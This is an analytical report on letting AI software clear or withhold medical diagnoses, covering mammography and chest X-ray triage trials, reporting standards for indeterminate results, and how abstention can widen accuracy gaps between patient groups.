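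The researchers set the lower threshold by deciding what share of cancers should score above it. The table shows the effect on exams from two screening sites that had supplied no training images. The warning threshold is the same in every row that uses software.

| Cancers intended to score above the lower threshold | Exams correctly cleared | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist without software | none | 87.2% | 93.4% |
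| 99% | 44.5% | 89.6% | 94.0% |
| 98% | 53.1% | 89.3% | 94.4% |
| 97% | 63.0% | 88.4% | 95.0% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |

Moving from the strictest setting to the loosest lets the software clear another 29% of exams but lowers sensitivity by 2.8 points. When the same software decided every case alone, its sensitivity was 84.6% and its specificity 91.3%, both lower than the radiologist's. It did better when paired with a radiologist because it decided only the cases in which its score was most reliable.

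The gain in sensitivity comes from the warnings, since clearing an exam cannot find a cancer. Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every warning, which is optimistic. They also counted only cancers that the programme had found at screening, which leaves out tumours that both readers missed. A sensitivity of 87.2% therefore means that a single reader caught 87.2% of the cancers the whole programme found. Vara, the company that developed the software, funded the study.

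### AITIC: both strategies for every woman

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested the idea in a working screening programme. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Nature Medicine, March 2026) reports results for 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. Each exam went through two strategies in parallel. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read it without AI. Under the AI strategy, the software Transpara scored it first. Low-risk exams counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help.

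| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' reading workload | 100% | 36.4% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The trial tested whether the AI strategy was *noninferior*, meaning not worse than standard reading by more than a margin fixed in advance. The strategy easily met this standard for cancer detection, which rose by 15.2%, but not for recall, which rose by 14.8%. Allegretto's news report *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* incorrectly describes the recall result as noninferior.

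The AI strategy recalled about 220 more women than standard reading and found about 30 more cancers. That is roughly seven extra recalls for each extra cancer, compared with between seven and eight recalls per cancer under standard reading, so the extra recalls were not obviously wasteful. But a programme with no spare clinic appointments would still have to find 15% more appointments, and the time radiologists save on reading does not automatically become time for biopsies.

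Leaving exams unread can only reduce the number of cancers found, so the AI strategy's increase in detection must come from the help radiologists received with the exams they did read. A programme that kept this help and also had people read the low-risk exams would find at least as many cancers but save much less work.

*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), an account by Transpara's manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, reports that the AI strategy, which left some exams unread, missed 11 cancers, while standard reading missed 54. It adds that 91% of the 11, which must be 10 cancers, had been noticed by only one of the two standard readers, so they may have been hard to see.

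Some of the 11 missed cancers may have been in exams that radiologists read with AI support and still called normal, so fewer than 11 may have been in unread exams. The figures imply that the AI strategy found 43 more cancers than standard reading, while the published detection rates imply about 30. One of the two counts probably uses a different definition of a missed cancer. If all 11 were in unread exams, they would equal about 5.6% of the roughly 197 cancers that standard reading found, or about one missed cancer per 1,800 women whose exams went unread.

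Nobody can yet count the tumours in the low-risk group that the standard readers also missed, because they would appear later as *interval cancers*, found between screening rounds. Both strategies ran on every woman, so two radiologists examined even the mammograms that the AI strategy would have left unread. The trial therefore tested the software's clearances against human reading, but not a service in which those clearances were final.

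The results also differed by type of image. For ordinary digital mammograms, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 women and recall by 1.3 percentage points. For tomosynthesis, which builds a layered picture of the breast from several angles, neither changed much, but workload fell by 65.5%. A clinic that uses only tomosynthesis should therefore expect to save labour without finding more cancers.

### Exams the software never scores

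The AITIC trial avoided some difficult exams by excluding women with breast implants and women with signs or symptoms of cancer, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registration. It also used only one manufacturer's mammography machines. The AI strategy sent every exam without a low-risk classification to double reading, a rule that would also cover an exam with no score. This default is safe, but it lowers the share of patients that the software can clear.

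*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* covers 17,421 women who attended screening in Aberdeen, Scotland, in 2023. A coding error in an old computer system kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI. The software did not read 10.4% of the exams it received because they met its exclusion criteria. The final analysis included 10,889 women, or 62.5% of those who attended.

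If a service with the same losses had used AITIC's strategy, and the software had cleared 63.6% of the exams it could score, it would have cleared 40% of the women who attended, or about 57% without the computer fault. The fault had no visible connection with the women's health, since cancer detection and recall were almost the same in those it affected and those it did not, but it would have sent thousands of extra exams to radiologists.

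### Why MASAI and PRAIM are not tests of unread clearance

Supporters of autonomous clearance often cite two larger studies, but in both of them radiologists looked at every exam.

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. According to its registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), the AI software Transpara scored each exam from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which the researchers expected to be about a tenth of the total. That would average 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. The actual reduction was 44.2%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review.

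AITIC used the same product as MASAI and cleared exams scoring 7 or below without a reader. The software produced the same kind of output in both trials, but among the women it could score, effective autonomy for clearance was zero under MASAI's rules and about 64% under AITIC's. A review can easily obscure this difference. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, which reviews 13 publications, has one category for all designs in which AI decides how many people, if any, read an exam. That category would include mammograms read by one person as well as those read by no one.

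MASAI has the follow-up that AITIC lacks. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a plausible range of 0.65 to 1.18. This rules out an increase of more than 20%, which the trial was designed to test, but does not prove a decrease. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

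These results support replacing the second reader of a low-risk exam, but they cannot justify removing the first, because a cancer that the software scored low still counts as a success for the AI-supported group if the remaining radiologist spotted it. In Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says that her team is running the software on the control group's exams. Two radiologists read those exams without seeing any scores, so the analysis may help by showing how many cancers people found among exams that the software would have called low-risk.

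*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study that followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Vara's software tagged 56.7% of exams as normal, but radiologists still read them. For each exam, radiologists could choose whether to use the software's viewer, which displayed the tags and warned them if they had passed over something highly suspicious.

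| | Read with the AI viewer | Read without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exams tagged normal | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Cancers that radiologists found among them | 20 | 25 |
| Rate | 1 in 7,700 | 1 in 4,300 |
| Share of all cancers detected in the group | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Radiologists who used the viewer found cancer in tagged exams about half as often as those who did not. They may have looked less carefully at exams marked normal. If so, the second column gives the better estimate of how many cancers would be missed if software cleared these exams unread. But the numbers are small, so chance could explain much of the gap, and the groups were not random. Some radiologists read the normal-tagged exams in the AI viewer and then switched to other software for the rest.

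Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if exams the software tagged as normal had gone straight to a normal result. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% higher in the real study, and recall would have been 15.0% lower instead of 2.5% lower. The large drop in recall is plausible because radiologists recalled 3,067 women with tagged exams and found cancer in 45 of them, or one in 68. Across the whole study, about one in seven recalled women had cancer.

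Those figures make a reasonable case for leaving the tagged exams unread. Reading each one twice takes more than half a million readings, or about 11,600 for every cancer found. If a missed case is 100 times as bad as needing a human reading, as assumed earlier, the readings are not worth making. To justify them, someone would have to value finding one cancer above that many readings, and some patients might. The calculation leaves out tumours that both the software and the radiologists missed, but human reading would not have found those either.

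The share of reading time saved is smaller than the share of exams closed. Jia and colleagues warn that the cases AI would close are probably the ones clinicians already finish fastest, and PRAIM's timings support this. In the AI group, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on an exam tagged normal and 67 seconds on any other. Leaving the 59.4% of exams tagged normal unread would therefore save about 46% of reading time. That figure may not apply everywhere, since readers who could not see the tags might have spent longer on the same exams.

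### How many cancers an unread group contains

Results from simulations on past exams vary widely. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* reports one in which the share of missed cancers rose steeply as the threshold went up. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe another, based on 30,724 tomosynthesis exams from Norway. The table compares both with the German and Spanish results. All cancer percentages are shares of the cancers that screening had detected.

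| Source | Exams left unread | Detected cancers lost |
|---|---|---|
| AuntMinnie | 60% | 0% |
| AuntMinnie | 70% | 0.3% |
| AuntMinnie | 80% | 2.6% |
| Yao and Chae | enough to cut readings by about 70% | 2.7% |
| PRAIM, both groups | 56.7% | 1.6% |
| AITIC | about 64% | up to 5.6%, on the manufacturer's count |

At around 70%, the share of cancers missed is nine times as large in one simulation as in the other. The two simulations used different software, images and women, and some of the estimates rest on very few cancers. A programme should therefore use its own past exams to set its threshold, including the mammograms of women who later developed interval cancers.

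ScreenPoint Medical states that neither Transpara's US clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use, so a hospital that copied AITIC's strategy would be using the product outside its intended purpose.

### Normal chest radiographs

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report on chest radiographs without a radiologist when it finds no abnormality. This certification and the 2018 American clearance of IDx-DR contradict a statement by Jia and colleagues that regulators have approved no AI device for autonomous use.

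In a 2023 study in Radiology, a Danish team led by Louis Plesner tested ChestLink on past chest radiographs from 1,529 hospital patients. Specialist chest radiologists judged 1,100 of the images abnormal and 429 normal. ChestLink cleared 120 of the normal images and 10 of the abnormal ones. Only one of those 10 had a critical finding. ChestLink's sensitivity was 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for the original hospital reports.

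The software was cautious, and so it cleared only 8.5% of patients. The make-up of the group limited that figure as much as the threshold did. If p is the share of patients with an abnormality, then

share cleared = (1 − p) × specificity + p × (1 − sensitivity)

In the Danish hospitals 72% of images were abnormal, so even perfect software could have cleared no more than 28% of patients. If the same sensitivity and specificity held in a screening programme where 5% of images were abnormal, the software would clear about 27% of patients. About one in 600 of the cleared images would be abnormal, compared with one in 13 of those ChestLink cleared in Denmark.

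*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of such studies, found the same dependence. The share of images cleared ranged from 15.0% to 99.8% across publications and averaged 42.3%. Differences between hospital patients and the general population explained much of the variation. In one study of more than half a million images, software cleared 54.8%, which the review describes as a practical benchmark. If a hospital with patients like those in Denmark planned its staffing around that figure, the software would clear far fewer images than planned.

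The average sensitivity in the review was 97.8%. Many chest abnormalities are trivial, such as an old healed fracture, so the number of misses alone is a poor guide to harm.

Plesner's team examined that problem in a second study, published in 2024, with different software and 1,961 patients. They adjusted the software until it missed as many abnormal images as the original radiology reports had, 158 in each case. The software's misses included 27 critical findings, while the radiologists' included 14. Comparing only the two sensitivities would not have revealed this difference in safety. At a much stricter setting with 99.9% sensitivity, the software could clear 24.5% of the normal images, or 9% of all patients.

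### Whether a confident score is enough

Pranav Rajpurkar, a medical AI researcher at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol support dividing cases between software and doctors. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, a report by the Radiological Society of North America on their 2025 editorial, explains that radiologists who work on the same image as an AI system don't know when to trust it, and tend to either ignore it or rely on it too much. Giving each its own cases avoids this problem. Under their *case allocation model*, AI handles some cases alone, such as normal screening results, while radiologists handle others and the two share the rest.

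The mammography studies do not fit the first half of this argument very well. In MASAI and PRAIM, radiologists who worked with AI found more cancers than those who worked without it, and AITIC's gain also came from exams that people read with AI support. Shared reading can evidently work when the software suits the task. The stronger reason for separating roles in screening is that it saves labour, since no form of shared reading could have removed nearly two-thirds of AITIC's readings. Rajpurkar and Topol want pilot programmes to measure accuracy, workload and patients' outcomes before hospitals adopt their models.

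Jia and colleagues also favour letting AI close some cases alone, but object to choosing those cases by the software's confidence. A confident score can be wrong, and it doesn't reflect what the doctor already knows about the patient or how much harm a mistake would do. They say the decision-referral design that Leibig and colleagues tested is the closest to their own, but criticise it for leaving those considerations out.

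Their alternative is a set of *delegation criteria*. A team of developers and clinicians first decides whether the task is suitable at all, which favours image reading over intensive care, where conditions change by the minute. It then weighs the following factors together:

- the patient's history, symptoms and other test results
- the consequences of each possible output
- the software's confidence
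- the kinds of case that the software is known to get wrong
- the kinds of case that people are known to get wrong

Jia and colleagues work through an example with COBIx, software that sorts biopsies from the large bowel into normal and four kinds of abnormal. A pathologist reads any slide that is out of focus or contains too little tissue. A pathologist also reads the biopsy if the patient has had a transplant, because transplant patients can develop a rare condition that COBIx has not learned to recognise. For the remaining biopsies, COBIx may issue a report by itself only if it is confident that the biopsy is normal and the doctor who took it also found the bowel normal when examining it with a camera. If COBIx finds the biopsy normal but the doctor's examination was abnormal, a pathologist reads the slide.

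The camera check adds information that the slide does not contain, much as the blood laboratory does by comparing a result with the patient's previous one. It improves safety to the extent that it catches abnormal cases the software misses. Suppose the software wrongly clears 2% of abnormal biopsies, and the bowel looks normal in 10% of patients with abnormal biopsies. If these errors were independent, only 0.2% of abnormal cases would pass both checks. But in microscopic colitis, the bowel typically looks normal through the camera and only the biopsy reveals the inflammation. The camera check therefore adds almost nothing for these patients, and their safety depends on COBIx.

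Extra criteria also reduce the work that software can take over. Between 30% and 40% of large-bowel biopsies are normal, so COBIx could correctly clear at most that share, even before the rules on transplants, image quality and camera findings are applied. Jia and colleagues do not report measurements of how many cases would remain or how many errors each rule would prevent.

The objection is sound in principle, and the second Danish study supports the part about consequences, since total errors were equal but critical errors differed twofold. The objection is weaker for breast screening than for biopsies. Most women who attend screening have no symptoms, so there is less clinical context to ignore, and AITIC had already excluded those with signs of cancer. Screening programmes still hold information that a threshold on the latest image may not use, such as a previous breast cancer or a lump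 that the woman mentions to the radiographer. A programme could test a rule for each of these on its past records by counting how many more exams the rule would send to radiologists and how many of the cancers in the unread group it would recover. A woman who reports a new lump should have a human assessment whatever that test shows, because a screening mammogram can look normal when the lump is cancer.

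## Reporting accuracy when some patients get no result

Studies usually summarise a diagnostic system's accuracy as sensitivity and specificity. Both are calculated from positive and negative results, so researchers have to decide how to handle patients who got neither. Leaving them out is simplest, but it can make a system look much more accurate than it is.

Suppose 1,000 patients come for testing, 100 of them have the disease, and the system gives no result for 200.

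| System's result | Patients with disease | Patients without disease |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 76 | 72 |
| No result | 20 | 180 |
| Negative | 4 | 648 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Statisticians call this a *3×2 table* because it has three possible results and two disease states. If the researchers drop the middle row, sensitivity is 76 out of 80, or 95%, and specificity is 648 out of 720, or 90%. But the system detected only 76 of the 100 people with disease and cleared 648 of the 900 without it.

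The same table gives quite different figures under other ways of counting the 200:

| Treatment of the 200 patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 95% | 90% |
| Count them as positive | 96% | 72% |
| Count them as negative | 76% | 92% |
| Worst case: count them all as errors | 76% | 72% |
| Best case: count them all as correct | 96% | 92% |

Counting the 200 patients without a result as positive gives the accuracy of a clinic that refers them by default. That clinic would refer 348 patients instead of 148, and 252 of the 348 would be healthy. Counting them as negative gives the accuracy of a clinic that sends them home without follow-up. The worst and best cases only mark the limits of what is possible, because a clinic would have to know who had the disease to produce either by following a rule. If the clinic sends the 200 to a human reader, its accuracy also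 depends on how well the reader assesses them.

When failures count as positive, every failure in a diseased patient raises the sensitivity. A system that failed on every patient would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Predictive values can hide failures too. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* describes heart scans in which 78 of 285 arteries could not be evaluated. Including those arteries cut overall accuracy from 87% to 66% and the share of positive results that were correct from 56% to 27%, but the share of negative results that were correct stayed at 95%. A buyer who wants software to clear patients will naturally ask for that last figure, but it doesn't show how many patients the software cannot clear.

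### Intention to diagnose

In drug trials, researchers usually analyse every patient in their assigned group, including those who never took the drug. Schuetz's *Use of 3x2 tables with an intention to diagnose approach* applies a similar principle to tests by analysing everyone whom doctors meant to diagnose. Under the rule in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a patient with no clear result counts as a false negative if they have the disease and a false positive if they don't, which is the worst case in the table above. The table needs a third column if the reference test, which establishes who has the disease, can also fail.

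Schuetz tried the approach on studies of heart scans for narrowed arteries. Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, reanalysed the same 26 studies and compared the ways of counting:

| Treatment of patients whose scans were not evaluable | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 98.0% | 87.4% |
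| Counted as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Counted as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Counted as errors | 91.7% | 76.2% |

Ma and colleagues think that intention to diagnose is too harsh. If failures happen at random among people with the disease and at random among people without it, the patients who get results are a fair sample of each group, and leaving out the rest biases neither sensitivity nor specificity. In the first example, the true sensitivity would then be 95%, and the worst-case 76% would be that 95% multiplied by the 80% of diseased patients who got a result.

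They tested this on 5,000 simulated collections of 30 studies each. With a tenth of results missing, intention to diagnose gave a sensitivity and a specificity that were each about 12% too low, while leaving out patients with no result gave almost exactly the right values. But leaving them out distorted the estimated prevalence, and therefore the predictive values, when failures were more common in patients with the disease than in those without it, or the reverse. Ma and colleagues offer a statistical model that corrects this.

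Their argument is correct if failures are random in this way, as they were in every simulation. Abstention violates this assumption by design, because the software withholds results in the cases it is most likely to get wrong. The hospital-stay software described earlier, for example, was far more accurate on the few cases it decided than on all cases. Ungradable images may also violate the assumption, since a cataract that makes one photograph ungradable may leave another just clear enough for the software to grade, but incorrectly.

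The two sides also measure different things. The 95% describes how well the software detects disease when it produces a result, which is useful to an engineer comparing two algorithms. The 76% is the chance that a person with disease who comes for testing will get a positive result, which a manager needs to know when planning for everyone else.

### Failed tests and unclear answers

*Diagnostic accuracy studies* (Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) recommends treating failed tests and unclear answers differently. A result is *invalid* if it is missing or the test did not work properly, as when skin bacteria contaminate a urine sample. It is *valid but inconclusive* if the test worked but the answer falls between positive and negative.

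Shinkins and colleagues would put only valid results in the 3×2 table and list the invalid ones separately with their causes, so that readers can judge whether the failures were related to disease. For a test that produces a score, they also want a plot of the raw scores of people with and without the disease.

One worked example is a scan for bladder cancer. Five of 747 scans failed for technical reasons unrelated to cancer, so leaving them out did not bias the accuracy estimates. Another 111, or 15%, were valid but inconclusive. Excluding these as well gave a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 100%. But patients with an inconclusive scan would still need a camera examination of the bladder, so if the scan is meant to replace an existing test, it makes sense to count them as positive. Specificity then falls to 83%, and the share of positive results that are correct falls from 99% to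 58%.

For diagnostic AI, ungradable photographs and software failures would go on the separate list, and abstentions and borderline scores would go in the third row. The manufacturer partly controls which group a case falls into, because a stricter quality check turns some borderline scores into ungradable images, which are then left out of the table. A study should therefore report the disease status of patients in both groups, which requires that patients whose photographs failed also have the reference test.

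### What the reporting standards require

Many journals ask authors to follow STARD, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy. According to EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*, the 2015 version requires authors to state how they handled indeterminate results on both the test under study and the reference test. The accompanying explanation encourages them to always report how often such results occurred and why, and mentions rates as high as 40%.

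An AI version followed a decade later. In *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025) describe 18 new or modified items, which they developed with more than 240 people. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* keeps the item on indeterminate results and has a separate one for missing data. It also includes items for a diagram of how participants moved through the study and a table comparing the system's results with those of the reference test.

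Neither version specifies which method to use. A study could leave out every failed photograph, say so in one sentence, and satisfy the item on indeterminate results. The AI checklist requires assessments of bias and fairness only "if undertaken", so a study can also comply without showing whether the software fails more often for older people or for one ethnic group. Compliance has also been poor. Shinkins and colleagues looked at reviews covering 1,156 studies of diagnostic tests and found that only 35% explicitly reported indeterminate and missing results.

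### The IDx-DR trial, counted in full

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), which describes the trial behind the first American clearance of such a system, reports missing results unusually well. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, and 892 completed all the procedures. Clinic staff with four hours of training took the photographs for IDx-DR, the system being tested. Certified photographers then took a separate set of wider images, which a specialist reading centre graded to provide the reference standard.

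The reading centre could not provide a complete grade for 40 participants. IDx-DR gave a result for 819 of the other 852, so the trial's *imageability*, the share of participants with a reference grade who also got a result from the software, was 96.1%. The accuracy figures are based on those 819 participants, who made up 91% of everyone enrolled.

Those 819 gave the published sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7%. The raw figures are 87.4% and 89.5%. They differ mainly because the researchers recruited extra people with poorly controlled diabetes and corrected the specificity for it. The paper also gives the reference grades of the 33 participants without a software result, so anyone can build the full table:

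| IDx-DR result | More than mild retinopathy | No or mild retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 173 | 65 |
| Insufficient image quality | 10 | 23 |
| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 |

If the 33 patients without a result count as positive, as they should for a clinic that refers them, sensitivity is 88.0% and specificity is 86.3%. Under intention to diagnose, the worst case, sensitivity is 83.2%, below the trial's goal of 85%, and specificity is again 86.3%. However, the formal statistical test required only that the trial rule out a sensitivity of 75%, and it still could. The system's failures hardly affect the conclusion because there were so few.

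In their worst-case analysis, Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that the software was wrong about all 40 participants without a reference grade, which lowered sensitivity to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%. This analysis leaves out the 33 participants whom the software could not grade. Also counting the ten diseased patients among them as missed would lower sensitivity to roughly 77%, and the trial could then no longer rule out a true sensitivity of 75%. The software is very unlikely to have been wrong about all 40, so these figures are lower limits.

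The 96.1% also depends on the protocol. Operators had three attempts, and if those failed, they gave drops to widen the pupils and had three more. Because 23.6% of participants needed the drops, a clinic that cannot give them can expect results for only about three-quarters of similar patients.

Scheetz, Koca and colleagues (2021), in *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, calculated accuracy under the two extreme assumptions about patients with no reference grade. They screened 236 people at Australian clinics and excluded 33 who had no usable grade from a human. Among the rest, their software had a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 87.7%. If all 33 had disease that needed referral, sensitivity would be 85.9%, and if none did, specificity would be 76.1%. The range is wide because the missing patients were 14% of the total, compared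 with 4% in the IDx-DR trial.

### How pupil drops raised a grader's specificity

Studies of human graders have the same reporting problem. Piyasena, Yip and colleagues trained two general physicians in Sri Lanka to photograph and grade the eyes of 700 people with diabetes, using a hand-held camera (*Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, 2019). Each physician graded every eye before and after pupil-widening drops, and ungradable images counted as positive. The table gives the first grader's results for detecting any retinopathy.

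| | Without drops | With drops |
|---|---|---|
| Ungradable eyes | 29.6% | 7.1% |
| Sensitivity | 82.7% | 79.3% |
| Specificity | 70.4% | 89.2% |

The second grader's specificity rose from 76.2% to 91.5% with pupil-widening drops because far fewer healthy eyes counted as positive merely for having an ungradable image. When Piyasena and colleagues left out the ungradable images, accuracy was not significantly different with and without drops, so the physicians were about equally good at reading the photographs they could read. Sensitivity fell slightly because, without drops, some diseased eyes had counted as detected when their images were ungradable, although nobody had seen any disease in them.

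These figures are per eye, but clinics refer patients. At least one eye was ungradable in 43% of patients without drops and 13% with drops. Since one bad photograph is enough for a referral, specificity per patient would probably be lower than the figures in the table. The researchers also excluded 40 eyes that the retina specialist could not examine, 37 of them because of an advanced cataract or similar clouding. Those eyes would have been among the hardest to photograph.

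### Which patients get no result

Failures are far from evenly spread, as the Indian Health Service's figures for older patients showed. The IDx-DR trial lists the characteristics of the 73 participants it could not analyse, from which one can work out how often each kind of participant dropped out:

| Participants | Not analysable |
|---|---|
| Under 65 | 38 of 604 (6%) |
| 65 or over | 35 of 288 (12%) |
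| Clear or artificial lens | 38 of 772 (5%) |
| Cloudy lens, or lens that nobody could grade | 35 of 120 (29%) |
| White | 34 of 557 (6%) |
| Black | 34 of 265 (13%) |

The gap is largest for the lens, although part of it may be an artefact, since a person whose lens nobody could grade may have had poor images of every kind. The trial paper states that race did not differ significantly between participants it could and could not analyse. That may hold for a test across all nine racial categories, several of which contain only a few people. A simple comparison of Black participants with everyone else gives a difference that chance would produce only about once in a thousand trials. But 40 of the 73 had a software result and lacked only the reference grade, so these figures do not show that IDx-DR itself failed more often for Black participants.

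*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a more reassuring trial of a newer system, in which 95.8% of participants got a result and this rate did not differ significantly by race, ethnicity or sex. The rates may still have differed, because a trial with few failures can easily miss a moderate difference between groups.

In the Australian clinics, which did not use pupil-dilating drops, small pupils caused 21 of the 33 exclusions and cataract caused seven. The excluded patients had a median age of 65 and had had diabetes for a median of 20 years, compared with 56 and 13 years for the others. They therefore had more reason than most to be screened. The software called fewer of them ungradable than the human graders did, rating four of the 33 as ungradable, marking 22 for referral and clearing seven.

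Age can also create an apparent difference between ethnic groups. In the London comparison of eight systems, people aged 75 or over made 25.5% of visits by white patients but 10.9% of visits by South Asian patients (Rudnicka and colleagues, supplement). Suppose software fails on 20% of visits by people in that age group and 5% of visits by younger people, whatever their ethnicity. It would then fail on 8.8% of visits by white patients and 6.6% of visits by South Asian patients. Rudnicka and colleagues avoid this problem by giving results for ethnicity and age together. However, they count failed images as positive, so a higher positive rate among older people without serious disease could mean more false alarms or more bad photographs, which need different remedies.

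### How abstention can widen gaps between groups

When software withholds its least confident results, average accuracy on the rest usually rises. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found that the benefit can go mostly to patients for whom the software already worked well.

One of the five data sets used chest X-rays to test detection of fluid around the lungs. Doctors often drain this fluid through a tube, so software can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube. These patients most need accurate detection because doctors may not have noticed or treated their condition.

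The following example uses invented figures for 10,000 patients. The software is correct for 90% of patients in a large group but only 40% in a small one, and it withholds every result below a confidence threshold.

| Group | Patients | Right with no abstention | Results issued with abstention | Right among those issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 9,000 | 90% | 5,600 | 98% |
| Small | 1,000 | 40% | 330 | 32% |
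| Both | 10,000 | 85% | 5,930 | 94% |

In the small group, more than two in three of the issued results are wrong, yet the software assigns high confidence to all of them. A report that gave only the bottom row would omit this and describe a clear success.

Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with the *margin*, which is the software's confidence in its answer, counted as positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. Abstention removes the cases with margins near zero and keeps those at both extremes. In the example, the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 1.28 for the large group and −0.25 for the small one, and the threshold is 1. Most of the small group's curve lies below zero, so removing the middle keeps a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. Jones and colleagues proved that for symmetric curves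 with a suitable shape, accuracy before any abstention determines whether a stricter threshold raises or lowers accuracy. For a bell curve, the dividing line is 50%.

Real margins are less regular. On the chest X-rays, accuracy in the worst-served group sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the software withheld more results. On celebrity photographs, where the task was to identify hair colour, it fell. Even when abstention raised accuracy in every group, it could widen the gap between groups. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, withholding half the results raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

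Abstention can reduce harm even when it lowers accuracy among issued results. In the example, the software gives the small group 600 wrong answers without abstention and about 225 with it. A stricter threshold cannot add wrong answers, because it only takes results away. The small group is therefore better off if a competent reader handles its withheld cases, even though its remaining results are less reliable. The danger is that staff will trust a definite result because they have heard that 94% of such results are correct.

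Jones and colleagues tested a remedy that is applied during training. They used *group DRO*, a method that focuses on whichever group is doing worst instead of on the average. The groups then had similar accuracy without abstention, and withholding results improved accuracy in every group. The method requires the developer to know which group each training case belongs to, which many medical records do not show.

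Raising the threshold only for the badly served group will not help if the software's most confident answers for that group are the least accurate. A hospital could instead route patients by the feature that misleads the software. A tube is easy to see on an X-ray, so every patient without one could go to a radiologist, however confident the software is. Radiologists would then do much of the work that the software was meant to save them, but this would protect the patients whose disease nobody has found yet.

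A hospital can write such a rule only if a study has shown which group is badly served. This requires a separate 3×2 table for each group, and few trials have enough participants for that. The IDx-DR trial had 33 participants without a software result, ten of them with disease. Splitting those ten by age and ethnicity would leave one or two people in most cells.

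## Calculating effective autonomy and safety for one algorithm under four routes

A clinic that knows how often its software fails, and how common disease is among those cases, can calculate how each fallback route would affect its patients and staff. This section uses an invented example with round numbers so that the arithmetic is easy to check.

Suppose 10,000 people come for screening and 1,000 of them (10%) have the disease. The software cannot grade the photographs of 2,000 people, 200 of whom have the disease, so prevalence is the same in this group as in everyone else. On gradable photographs, the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. Assume for now that every referred patient attends and that the specialist is always right.

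### Working through the four routes

The 8,000 patients with gradable photographs get the same results on every route. The software refers 720 of the 800 with disease and wrongly clears the other 80. It clears 6,480 of the 7,200 healthy patients and wrongly refers the other 720. In total, it refers 1,440 patients and clears 6,560.

Under default referral, the 2,000 ungradable patients also go to the specialist, so there are 1,440 + 2,000 = 3,440 referrals. The specialist finds all 200 diseased patients among the ungradable ones, so missed cases stay at 80.

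Now suppose staff retake the ungradable photographs once and half become gradable. The software grades another 1,000 patients, 100 with disease and 900 without. It refers 180 (90 with disease and 90 without) and clears 820 (10 with disease and 810 without). The 1,000 who are still ungradable go to the specialist. Total referrals are 1,440 + 180 + 1,000 = 2,620, clearances are 6,560 + 820 = 7,380, and missed cases are 80 + 10 = 90.

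On the third route, a human reader looks at all 2,000 failed sets of photographs and can interpret 1,700, from 170 patients with disease and 1,530 without. If she is exactly as accurate as the software, she refers 306 patients (153 with disease and 153 without) and clears 1,394 (17 with disease and 1,377 without). The 300 she cannot read go to the specialist. Total referrals are 1,440 + 306 + 300 = 2,046, and total missed cases are 80 + 17 = 97.

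The last route treats a missing result as a normal one. Referrals stay at 1,440, clearances rise to 6,560 + 2,000 = 8,560, and missed cases rise to 80 + 200 = 280. Few clinics would make this a written policy, but a clinic can end up doing it unintentionally. *Diabetic retinopathy screenings in West Virginia*, a study of a remote screening programme, found that doctors handled ungradable results inconsistently, and that some patients learned of theirs only by seeing the word "ungradable" in their online record.

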